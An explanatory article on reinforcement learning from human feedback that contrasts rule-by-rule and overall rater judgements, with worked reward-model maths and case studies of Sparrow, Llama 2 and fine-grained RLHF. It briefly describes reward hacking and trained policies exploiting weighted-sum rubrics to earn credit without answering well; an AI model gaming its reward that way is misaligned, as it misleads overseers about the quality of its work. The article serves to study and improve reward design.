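# Judging AI outputs rule by rule or as a whole in reinforcement learning from human feedback

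## How raters' judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that no program can compute. A coding model can learn from whether its code passes the tests, but a person has to read a reply to an upset customer and give an opinion on it. The introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control (the engineering theory of steering a system to best meet a chosen objective). The influence of economics is the easiest to see, because RLHF treats a person's choice between two texts as evidence of the unobserved numerical value each text has for that person.

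Developers can ask raters which of two outputs is better overall (an overall judgement), or they can write rules and ask, for each one separately, whether an output broke it (a rule judgement). Sparrow, a dialogue system that DeepMind built in 2022, used both. Developers train on both kinds of judgement with the same methods, but the two provide different information.

### From judgements to a trained model

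RLHF has three steps: collect judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model (the policy) against that reward model. The policy has usually had some training on example conversations beforehand.

To collect judgements, a developer samples two or more replies to the same prompt and shows them to a rater. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that raters are asked to judge replies rather than write them because people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could produce the better one. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties. In practice, almost everyone then reduces each judgement to a chosen reply and a rejected one.

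The policy will produce far more text during training than people could read, so the developer fits a reward model to stand in for the raters. This is typically a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. The raters supplied only winners and losers, though, so the developer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each reply a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that A beats B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p=e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

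$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its internal weights $\theta$ so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. For one prompt $x$ with chosen reply $y_c$ and rejected reply $y_r$, the loss to minimise is

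$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen reply scores two points lower, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The formula doesn't include how strongly the rater preferred the chosen reply. Meta added a margin term for strong preferences when it trained Llama 2 in 2023, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains shrank at scale.

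The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and the reply that wins a comparison may still be bad. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), who introduced Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, addressed this by letting raters flag comparisons in which every reply was poor and pushing the scores of those replies below zero.

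In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". There is reason to doubt the model because people's preferences shift with time and with the framing of the question. On complicated material, preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of single scores can reproduce that.

In the last step the policy writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. The standard objective is

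$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The expectation is the average reward over prompts and over replies from the policy $\pi$. The second term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the initial policy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without such a penalty, training can collapse onto a single high-reward reply, which is why Glaese and colleagues included one. Even with the penalty, the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for the raters' opinion. Reward hacking, where the score rises while the quality falls, is therefore possible whichever question the raters answered.

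When raters judge rule by rule, they say yes or no to whether a dialogue broke a particular rule, so the developer can fit an ordinary classifier to their answers. Sparrow used a rule-conditional reward model, a single model that takes a rule and a dialogue and estimates the probability $q$ that the rule was broken. The loss is $-\log q$ when the rater said yes and $-\log(1-q)$ when the rater said no. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, $q$ has a meaning that doesn't depend on the other replies, so 0.02 always means a low chance of a violation.

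The price is a further decision. With many rules there are many numbers, and the policy needs one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the common solution as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. This is aggregation. A rater who gives an overall judgement does the weighing in their head, case by case. With rule judgements the developer does it in advance, or fits the weights to data.

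### One reply, three questions

Suppose a user writes that she has £20,000 in savings and asks what to do with it. The model congratulates her warmly, tells her to put it all into a technology fund this week, assures her that it will double within five years, and offers to help with the forms. A second, drier response from the same model explains how savings accounts, bonds and funds differ and mentions that a qualified adviser could look at her circumstances.

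When asked which reply is better, one rater may pick the warm one because it is friendly and actually answers the question. Another may think about the woman's savings and pick the dry one. The developer receives only an A or a B, and cannot tell whether the warmth, the directness or the reckless promise decided the choice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that this problem had weakened some of Sparrow's rules, since many of their preference raters had never done the rule-rating task and may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

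A rater can also be asked whether the warm reply broke the rule "Do not offer financial advice", one of Sparrow's 23 rules, which has a proviso that general questions about investment are fine. It did, regardless of its politeness, and the rater can decide this without seeing the dry reply. The rater must still judge which side of the proviso a given sentence falls on, even one like "a qualified adviser could help", which is presumably not advice. The label also covers only this rule, so it doesn't record the promise that the money will double, which is arguably the worst thing in the reply. Recording that would take another rule that covers false or unsupported claims.

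One can also ask whether the text contains some feature. The warm reply names a particular kind of investment and presents a future return as certain, and it does not contain an apology. These statements describe the reply without judging it. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper from OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) built a reward out of such neutral statements, which they call propositions. They used a separate set of rules to specify which combinations of propositions they wanted for each kind of request. For example, the ideal refusal of a dangerous request includes a short apology, but refusing at all is a fault when the developer's policy says to answer.

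Keeping feature labels separate from the rules that use them matters when a developer's policy changes. If the company decides next year that its model may recommend investments, the feature labels remain true and only the rule needs editing. The old rule judgements would record compliance with a rule that no longer applies, and the old overall judgements would reflect the former policy to an unknown degree, depending on how far raters had followed it, if at all.

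### Four differences that are easy to confuse

People who contrast "holistic" with "fine-grained" feedback may have any of four things in mind, and a developer can vary each without the others.

Judgements can differ in how many verdicts they involve. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from educational testing. In a holistic judgement, the rater gives one verdict. In an analytic judgement, the rater scores several broad qualities, and in an atomic judgement, the rater answers a yes-or-no question. Rule judgements are atomic. Separate scores for safety and helpfulness are analytic, and each such quality is a dimension, not a rule.

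Whether a rater compares replies or scores them individually is a separate choice from whether they judge rule by rule or overall. Overall judgements are usually comparisons, but a rater can give one reply four out of five overall. Rule judgements are usually absolute, but a rater could say which of two replies breaks a rule more badly. Asking for a single verdict hides the rater's reasons, whether that verdict is a choice between two replies or a mark out of ten. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that pairwise comparison collapses all the criteria into a single choice, but this objection applies equally to a single overall score. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) raises an objection specific to comparison, which is that a pairwise judge gives relative preferences but no independent score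 for a single reply, so its output is awkward to use directly as a reward. The traditional solution is to fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to the preferences.

Judgements also differ in how much text they cover. A rater can assess a whole answer or mark the one sentence that is false. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) call this density and treat it separately from the category of error. Their experiment on toxic language used one category and one scoring model, and varied only whether the reward came after each sentence or once at the end. Scoring each sentence worked better, which is a benefit of "fine-grained" feedback that does not come from splitting quality into rules.

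The number of reward models need not match the number of questions. A single rule-conditional reward model covers many rules, whereas Wu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three error categories in their question-answering experiment.

Most published comparisons change more than one of these differences at once. The question-answering experiment, for example, compared a single reward model fitted to comparisons of whole answers with three reward models fitted to absolute error labels, one each for parts of sentences, sentences and the whole answer. The three models did better, but the result alone cannot show how much of the gain came from asking about errors separately and how much from locating them. A claim that either rule judgements or overall judgements work better is only as reliable as the experiment's control over the other three differences.

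### What agreement between raters measures

Researchers often compare types of question by inter-rater agreement, which is how consistently independent raters give the same label to the same output. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleadingly high because raters sometimes agree by chance. For example, if two raters answered at random but each said "no violation" 90% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracting the result from 1. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. With the proportions in this example, raters who agreed on 91% of outputs would score only about 0.5.

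High agreement makes labels less noisy, so a reward model can learn more from each one. But it doesn't make the labels right, since raters can share a mistake or agree easily about something trivial. Low agreement doesn't always mean that someone made an error, because two people who weigh warmth against prudence differently will disagree about the savings replies however carefully they read. Splitting a question up can also create new things to disagree about. Wu and colleagues found higher agreement on their concrete error labels than on pairwise comparisons, but the same workers seldom agreed exactly on where an error began and ended.

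### Graders in place of raters

Since 2024 developers have increasingly used a grader, a language model that replaces the human rater, to judge whether outputs follow each rule. Cost is an obvious reason. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while the AI equivalent costs less than a cent. Judging twenty rules separately multiplies the number of verdicts by twenty. Mu and colleagues hand-labelled 518 replies to tune their grader's instructions, whereas Sparrow, by their count, had needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations.

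The usual format now is the rubric, a list of criteria that is often specific to one prompt. *RubricEval* (2026) describes a process in which the grader checks each criterion independently and a formula combines the results. Many of the people involved now write criteria instead of judging outputs. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. The shift away from human raters is less complete for overall judgements, and according to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

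The change of judge adds another variable to the four above. In Mu and colleagues' tests, mean accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five graders in rubric-based training on medical and scientific questions and found that the choice of grader alone substantially changed the quality of the resulting policy. Xie and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-4o as their reference grader, checked 600 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by the importance of the criterion. The disagreements clustered in softer criteria such as completeness and clarity, where findings about graders are least likely to carry over to human raters.

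## What three systems asked raters and built from the answers

Sparrow, Llama 2 and the question-answering version of fine-grained RLHF date from 2022 and 2023, before graders took over much of the checking, and all three learned from human raters. Their developers had to decide what to ask raters, what kind of reward model to fit to the answers, and how to combine several scores into the one number used to train the policy. Each system mixes rule judgements and overall judgements in a different way.

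### Sparrow: one rule per conversation, plus a choice of replies

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents*, the September 2022 post that announced Sparrow, describes the aim as an AI that communicates in a more helpful, correct and harmless way. Those terms are too broad to determine how a rater should judge a particular reply, so Glaese and colleagues broke them down into 23 rules in ordinary language. One rule forbids threats, for example, and another forbids financial advice. Each rule is short and can be understood on its own. The list also includes a catch-all rule against general harm, and asking raters about that rule comes fairly close to asking them for an overall judgement of safety.

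Sparrow's raters did two separate tasks. In adversarial probing, a participant read a single rule and then chatted with Sparrow, trying to get it to break that rule. Afterwards, the participant or another annotator recorded whether Sparrow had followed it. In the preference task, a rater made the usual kind of overall judgement, reading an unfinished dialogue and picking the best of several candidate replies to continue it.

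Because participants saw one rule per conversation, the dialogues should contain many borderline cases that ordinary chat would seldom produce. A participant with the financial-advice rule, for example, will ask about savings and will probably test the proviso that allows general questions. But raters left most rules unjudged in any given dialogue, and the developers relied on a reward model to estimate the missing judgments.

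DeepMind made that model, the rule-conditional reward model, by fine-tuning Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model. The input is a dialogue and the text of one rule, set in a template that asks whether Sparrow followed the rule. The score is the probability that the model gives to "yes" rather than "no". If $q_i$ is the estimated probability that the dialogue broke rule $i$, this score is $f_i = 1-q_i$. Scoring a dialogue on all 23 rules means running the model 23 times, once per rule.

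Glaese and colleagues trained the model jointly on all the rules, so it can apply what it learns from medical and financial cases to legal advice. A separate classifier for legal advice would learn only from conversations about legal advice. Because the rule is part of the input, a developer can reword or add a rule without building another model, though the estimates for a new rule could be poor if the rule resembles nothing in the training data.

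A second model, also fine-tuned from Chinchilla, learned from the raters' choices of the best reply. Glaese and colleagues wanted it partly to catch problems their rules didn't cover.

DeepMind combined the two models' scores in two places, with a different formula in each. The simpler use is reranking, in which Sparrow writes several candidate replies (eight in the main tests) and sends the user the one with the highest score. No further training takes place. The score is

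$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{R_p}}{e^{R_p}+e^{\bar{R}_p}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)^{1/n},$$

where $R_p$ is the candidate's preference score, $\bar{R}_p$ is the average preference score of all the candidates, and $n$ is the number of rules. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula again. It estimates the chance that a rater would pick this candidate over an imaginary one of average quality. The other factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores, which one gets by multiplying all $n$ of them and taking the $n$th root. Without the root, a reply that had a 98% chance of following each of 23 rules would get a factor of only 0.63, and every rule added to the list would pull it lower. With the root the factor is 0.98 however long the list is, although the same root also dilutes a single broken rule.

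A candidate reply with a preference score one point above the average and a rule factor of 0.90 gets a total of $0.73 \times 0.90 = 0.66$. A blander reply with an average preference score and a rule factor of 0.99 gets $0.50 \times 0.99 = 0.50$ and loses. The blander reply would win only if the first reply's rule factor fell below about 0.68, so a one-point lead in preference can make up for a substantial deficit on the rules.

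In reinforcement learning, DeepMind added the scores instead of multiplying them. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the core of the reward is

$$r = \operatorname{norm}(R_p) + \operatorname{norm}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right),$$

where norm means shifting and rescaling a score so that the two kinds vary over a similar range. Some step like this is unavoidable. Preference scores have no natural unit and may differ by several points from one reply to the next, while the average of 23 probabilities may move by a few hundredths. Added together as they stood, the preference scores would swamp the rules.

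Normalising makes both terms vary by similar amounts, so the overall choice of a best reply counts for about as much as all 23 rules together. Suppose preference scores typically vary by two points and rule averages by 0.03. A reply that raters would like two points more than usual can then have a rule average 0.03 lower than usual and still get the same combined score as a typical reply. The trade-off between pleasing raters and following rules therefore depends on the spread of the scores, and it differs from the trade-off in reranking.

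*RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that reads a principle in natural language along with several replies, writes out its reasoning, and returns scores and a ranking. It is trained on lists of replies ranked according to a stated principle, with the goal of handling principles it hasn't seen. These principles resemble Sparrow's earlier rules, but they are used to rank replies, whereas Sparrow's rules are used to judge whether a dialogue breaks them.

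The wording of the standard matters too. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which introduced the DeepSeek-GRM reward models, reports a preliminary test of language models as judges. Principles the judges wrote themselves barely improved their accuracy. Principles written by GPT-4o helped noticeably once the researchers had kept only those that led to correct verdicts. Because that filter relied on the right answers, the test shows that good principles help, but not how a developer could recognise them in advance.

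### Llama 2: overall judgements within two dimensions

For each comparison, a Meta rater wrote a prompt, read two replies from different variants of the model and had to choose one, without going through a list of rules (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). The rater also said whether the chosen reply was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (the last option doubled as "unsure"). Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

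Meta asked raters to judge replies as a whole, but collected these judgements separately for helpfulness and safety, with different instructions for each. In the helpfulness task, raters considered how well each reply met the request. In the safety task, they wrote prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour and picked the safer reply. Separating the tasks spared raters from weighing helpfulness against safety when, for example, a user asked how to make a bomb and the reply gave detailed directions.

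The safety guidelines named specific concerns, including criminal activity, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on medicine, law and money, but raters didn't give a separate verdict on each one. If the warm reply about the £20,000 breached the financial-advice guideline, it would presumably lose the comparison, and the data would show only that it lost.

Raters in the safety task also gave each pair one of three labels. In 18% of pairs the preferred reply was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. These labels were the closest thing in Llama 2 to a rule judgement, with "be safe" as the only rule. The label alone could not have decided the winner in the 82% of pairs where both replies were safe or both were unsafe, so raters must have been comparing degrees of safety or other qualities.

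Touvron and colleagues left out pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, on the grounds that people would also prefer the safer reply. This policy decision kept raters' overall choices out of the reward model's training data when they conflicted with the safety label, so the data isn't purely a record of preferences.

Meta trained a separate reward model for each dimension because Touvron and colleagues expected a single model to have trouble when helpfulness and safety conflict. Each model was still trained on some data from the other dimension. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, mixed with some of its safety comparisons and open-source preference data. The safety model used Meta's safety data and Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mix. That 10% was especially useful for pairs in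 which both replies were safe. A possible explanation is that raters tended to choose the more helpful of two safe replies, which would mean that the safety comparisons also reflected many judgements about helpfulness.

To make use of the strength ratings, Meta added a margin $m$ to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)-m\big).$$

Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins. In the larger set, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Suppose the model scores the chosen reply two points above the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.13 and the model has little left to correct. If the rater chose "significantly better", the margin of 3 raises the loss to $-\log\sigma(-1)$, or 1.31, and it doesn't fall to 0.13 until the lead reaches five points. In Touvron and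 colleagues' definition, the margin depends only on the preference rating for the pair, though Lambert describes it as the difference between two annotators' ratings. Average accuracy rose by about half a percentage point, but the scores also moved towards the extremes, which can make the reinforcement learning that follows less stable.

Meta used the safety label in an additional loss term that trained the safety model to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. This gave the scores a fixed reference point, which comparisons don't supply. Meta needed one because its formula for combining the two dimensions depends on a threshold.

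Sparrow's formulas blend their scores, while Llama 2's picks one of two. Let $R_s$ be the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta had tagged the prompts in its dataset that seemed likely to draw out unsafe replies. The combined score is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta then converted $R_c$ to $\ln\big(R_c/(1-R_c)\big)$, which stretches the 0-to-1 scale back over all real numbers. It then standardised the results and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy.

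Suppose two replies to an untagged prompt both have a helpfulness score of 0.80. One has a safety score of 0.14, which is below the threshold, so its combined score is 0.14 and its converted score is −1.82. The other has a safety score of 0.16, which is above the threshold, so its combined score is its helpfulness score of 0.80, which converts to +1.39. A difference of 0.02 in estimated safety changes the converted score by 3.2 points. On a tagged prompt, the same two replies would get −1.82 and −1.66, because the safety score would be used for both.

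On an untagged prompt, safety scores above the threshold don't affect the reward, so replies with safety scores of 0.16 and 0.99 get the same reward if they are equally helpful. The switch can even give the less safe of two replies a higher reward. If both had a helpfulness score of 0.05, a reply with a safety score of 0.14 would get −1.82, while one with a safety score of 0.16 would get −2.94. This may have been rare in practice, but it follows from choosing between the scores instead of blending them.

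Touvron and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.15 based on how well it separated safe from unsafe replies in Meta's safety test set. Of the replies that scored below the threshold, 89% were unsafe (a precision of 0.89). The threshold caught 55% of all unsafe replies (a recall of 0.55). The misses matter less on tagged prompts, where the safety score is always the reward.

The threshold only makes a difference on untagged prompts, however, and the test set came from raters who were trying to provoke unsafe replies. By the label percentages, about 44% of the replies in the safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, then at a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of safe replies. Suppose that only one in fifty replies to everyday prompts is unsafe, and that the threshold has the same recall and wrongly flags the same share of safe replies.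 Then only about one flagged reply in six would be unsafe, and the rest would be harmless replies that lost their helpfulness reward. The true precision on everyday prompts could be higher or lower than that, but it is probably below 0.89.

Meta simplified the design in its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a reward model "covering different capabilities". For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen reply to improve it, which gave a ranking of three replies, with the edited reply first, then the chosen, then the rejected. Annotators thus supplied more information per prompt, but all of it was still comparative.

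### Fine-grained RLHF: marking errors where they occur

Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark where a model's answers had faults. The model answered ambiguous factual questions from a set of Wikipedia passages, and the workers could check every claim against those passages. They also saw a reference answer written by a person. The researchers chose 15 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification test.

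A worker read one model answer, highlighted each stretch of text that contained an error, and chose the error's type from a list of five. The researchers later merged the five types into two categories, one for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and one for claims that the passages contradicted or did not support. A third category, missing information, applied to the whole answer, and the worker identified the passage sentences that the answer should have used. Finally, the worker corrected the answer.

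The categories were not independent, because a worker could give a stretch of text only one error type and irrelevance took priority over falsehood. A remark that was both irrelevant and untrue therefore counted only as irrelevant. Of all the marked stretches, 76% fell under irrelevance, repetition or incoherence and 24% under factual error, but the priority order lowered the factual share. In Sparrow's design, by contrast, the same dialogue can break two rules.

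Since workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, Wu and colleagues turned the highlights into labels on fixed segments. They labeled relevance for each sub-sentence, splitting sentences at commas and semicolons, factual accuracy for each sentence, and completeness for the whole answer. A segment counted as faulty if any part of it overlapped a highlighted error, but they ignored relevance highlights shorter than five words, many of which carried little information. The relevance reward model gives +1 or −1 after each sub-sentence, and the factual accuracy model does the same after each sentence.

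Wu and colleagues trained the completeness model differently, on comparisons. They cited earlier evidence that people judge whole texts more reliably by comparing them than by classifying their errors. They built the comparisons from workers' corrected answers, without asking workers to pick the winners. They matched each part of a corrected answer to a sentence in the passages, which gave them a list of the information that a complete answer should contain. They then drew four new answers from the language model, matched those to the passages likewise, and ranked them by how much of the list they covered. This produced 6,821 pairs, which they used to train the completeness model with the same Bradley–Terry loss that a model of overall preference would use.

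The total reward for an answer, again leaving out the penalty for drift, is

$$R(x,y) = 0.3\sum_{j} a_j + 0.5\sum_{k} b_k + 0.3\,c,$$

where $a_j$ is the relevance verdict on sub-sentence $j$, $b_k$ is the factual verdict on sentence $k$, and $c$ is the completeness score. During training each part of the reward arrives at the end of the segment it describes, so the policy gets a signal about the faulty sentence itself and not only about the answer that contains it.

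This method could be applied to a shortened version of the warm reply about savings, with suitable passages supplied: "Congratulations on saving so much! Put it all in a technology fund this week, and it will double within five years." If the relevance model scores the congratulations −1 and each of the two parts of the second sentence +1, the relevance total is $0.3 \times (-1+1+1) = 0.3$. If the factual model scores the first sentence +1 and the second −1 because of the promise, the factual total is $0.5 \times (1-1) = 0$. The answer's reward is then 0.3 plus whatever completeness adds.

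The sentence with the false promise raises the total reward by 0.1, because its two relevant parts add 0.6 and its falsehood subtracts 0.5. Without the comma, the sentence would count as one sub-sentence and lower the reward by 0.2. A true sentence of the same shape would add 1.1, so the reward still favors truth over falsehood. But the formula sums the scores without dividing by the number of segments, so the weight of an error category depends partly on how many segments its model scores.

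The researchers chose the weights by fixing the factual weight at 0.5, trying values from 0 to 0.5 for the other two, and keeping a combination under which all three rewards rose during training. Changing only the relevance weight made the trained model's answers shorter or longer. The workers had said which parts of an answer were false and which were irrelevant, but nobody had asked them how many irrelevant clauses are as bad as one false sentence.

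For a baseline, the same workers compared answers in pairs, considering all the errors they could find, and Wu and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on 14,981 of those choices. Either task took about six minutes per question. In that time a worker could annotate one answer in detail or compare four, so spending equal time on the two tasks did not give the two reward models the same number of answers to learn from.

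### Between separate rules and a single verdict

A developer could build the reward entirely from yes-or-no answers about separate rules, or entirely from which reply raters preferred overall. Of the three systems, Llama 2 is closest to the second approach. Its raters compared whole replies, and its design differs from a single overall judgment only in splitting the comparison into two dimensions and adding a safety label.

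Either of the other two systems could be considered closer to separate rules, depending on the measure. Sparrow asked far more specific questions, with 23 rules against fine-grained RLHF's three error categories, but about half of its training reward came from an overall choice of the best reply. Fine-grained RLHF used no overall judgement in its reward, and it based both relevance and factual accuracy on absolute labels. However, its categories are much broader than Sparrow's rules. One of them, "irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent", covers several different complaints.

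All three systems kept some comparative judgement, for largely unrelated reasons. Glaese and colleagues wanted to catch faults outside their rules. Touvron and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because the format let them collect more varied prompts. Wu and colleagues thought comparison was more reliable for judging a complete text. The developers left to comparison qualities that vary by degree, such as helpfulness and completeness, where there is no obvious point at which a reply breaks a rule. It is easier to ask raters a yes-or-no question about a threat or a false statement.

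## What follows from the arithmetic of combining rules

Suppose a rule model like Sparrow's scores a reply on 23 rules. It estimates a probability of 0.1 that the reply followed the rule on financial advice, and a probability of 1 for each of the other 22 rules. The developer wants to combine these scores into a single number. The arithmetic mean is $(0.1+22)/23=0.961$, the geometric mean is $0.1^{1/23}=0.905$, and the minimum is 0.1.

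The arithmetic mean equals 1 minus the expected number of violations divided by the number of rules, which here is $1-0.9/23$. It is a sensible score if all violations are equally harmful and their harms add up. The minimum is an upper bound on the probability that the reply followed every rule, and in this example it equals that probability. The geometric mean has no similarly simple interpretation. It averages the logarithms of the scores, so it drops faster than the arithmetic mean when one score gets close to zero.

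The formulas can also rank two replies differently. A second reply that scores 0.96 on every rule has an arithmetic mean of 0.960, slightly below that of the first reply, which almost certainly gave financial advice. The second reply has a higher geometric mean (0.960 against 0.905) and a much higher minimum. If violations are independent, it has a 39% chance of having broken no rules, compared with 10% for the first.

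Longer lists dilute a single violation further, unless the developer uses the minimum:

| Number of rules, one scored 0.1 and the rest 1 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.820 | 0.631 | 0.1 |
| 23 | 0.961 | 0.905 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.1 |

A developer who adds rules about unrelated matters therefore unintentionally weakens the penalty for bad financial advice. Sparrow's reranking multiplies the geometric mean by the estimated chance that a rater would prefer the reply to an average one, so a reply that breaks no rules and has average appeal scores 0.5. A reply with a 90% chance of having broken a rule has a geometric mean of 0.905, so it scores higher if it is slightly more appealing, with an estimated chance of being preferred above $0.5/0.905$, or about 55%.

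### What normalising restores

For reinforcement learning, Sparrow's developers used the arithmetic mean, which dilutes a violation most, but they divided it by its running standard deviation before adding the preference score. This undoes some of the dilution. Suppose a share $p$ of replies break one of $n$ rules, each losing $0.9/n$, and all other replies have perfect scores. The standard deviation of the mean is then $(0.9/n)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the penalty measured in standard deviations is

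$$\frac{0.9/n}{(0.9/n)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

If 10% of replies break a rule, a violation lowers the score by 3.3 standard deviations whether the list has five rules or a hundred, because the number of rules cancels. If training brings the share down to 1%, the penalty rises to about 10 standard deviations, so the trade-off between rules and preference shifts during training even though nobody has changed a weight.

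In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because rule scores also vary when no rule is broken. Suppose the scores on the other rules fluctuate independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If 10% of replies break a rule, a violation lowers a reply's normalised score by 2.5 standard deviations on a list of 23 rules but by only 1.6 on a list of 100. Normalising also can't change how the mean ranks replies, since it only shifts and rescales the scores, so the reply with 0.96 on every rule still loses.

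### When one merit should make up for another fault

Any average lets a good score on one rule make up for a bad score on another, and sometimes a developer wants this. For example, an answer that surveys the arguments for a policy and misses one out of ten should still get most of the marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards that used language-model graders throughout, compared a plain weighted sum with a stricter scheme. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards breadth, the weighted sum scored only one or two points higher at both model sizes.

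When a parent asks for medical advice about a baby with a fever, a rubric may give equal weight to a correct decision about urgent care and to a reminder about fluids. The reminder is much easier to produce. Under a weighted sum, a response gets credit for the reminder even if its decision about urgent care is wrong, and trained policies learn to exploit this.

The stricter scheme puts related criteria into a group that earns credit only if all of them are met. Suppose a rubric has just these two criteria, and the policy gets the urgent-care decision right 30% of the time, independently of whether it mentions fluids. Under an equally weighted sum, always including the fluids reminder instead of never including it adds 0.5 to the expected reward. In a group it adds 0.3, because the reminder earns nothing when the decision is wrong. If the reminder is always included, going from 30% to 100%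 correct decisions adds 0.35 under the sum and 0.7 in the group. Grouping the criteria therefore moves the incentive towards the difficult one, even though their wording stays the same.

Putting all the criteria into one group would rule out compensation but leave the policy with little to learn from. The study's training algorithm sampled eight replies to each prompt and learned from the differences between their rewards. If a policy satisfies each of 23 criteria 90% of the time, independently, only about 9% of its replies satisfy all of them. Every reply would then score zero in 48% of batches, and those batches would provide no signal. When the researchers merged everything into one group, about two thirds of batches had identical rewards. Using the minimum has a related drawback, since improving on any rule except the worst doesn't change the reward.

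The researchers settled on two to five groups per prompt and added the group scores together, so a reply can still make up for failing one group by passing another. Llama 2's training switches to the safety score when that score falls below a threshold, which also limits compensation, but only between safety and helpfulness.

### A fault that no rule names

Suppose another reply to the woman with £20,000 is polite and accurate, but is mostly about American retirement accounts that she can't open. None of the 23 rules mentions the user's country, and the reply scores 1 on all of them. The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are all 1, as they would be for a reply about British accounts. Any formula that uses only the rule scores gives the same result for two replies with the same scores.

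*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this directly. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, added a recommendation for a needless high-risk test, and scored the answers again. No criterion forbade the test, and under the weighted sum the reward rose by 0.3 points, less than the change of about one point from a paraphrase that kept the meaning. With the same criteria grouped, the added recommendation lowered the reward by only 1.4 points. The full scheme also rewrites each group and adds a sentence naming a condition that cancels its credit, and under it the reward fell by 5.8 points. Most of the penalty therefore came from changing the text the grader read rather than from changing the formula that combined the criteria.

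Glaese and colleagues wrote that Sparrow's list of rules would need substantial expansion before real-world use. Their catch-all rule against general harm might cover some omissions.

A rater who simply picks the better reply can penalise the American accounts without a rule. If the two replies are otherwise equal and raters reject the faulty one in 80% of pairs, the Bradley–Terry model implies a score gap of

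$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln 4\approx 1.39.$$

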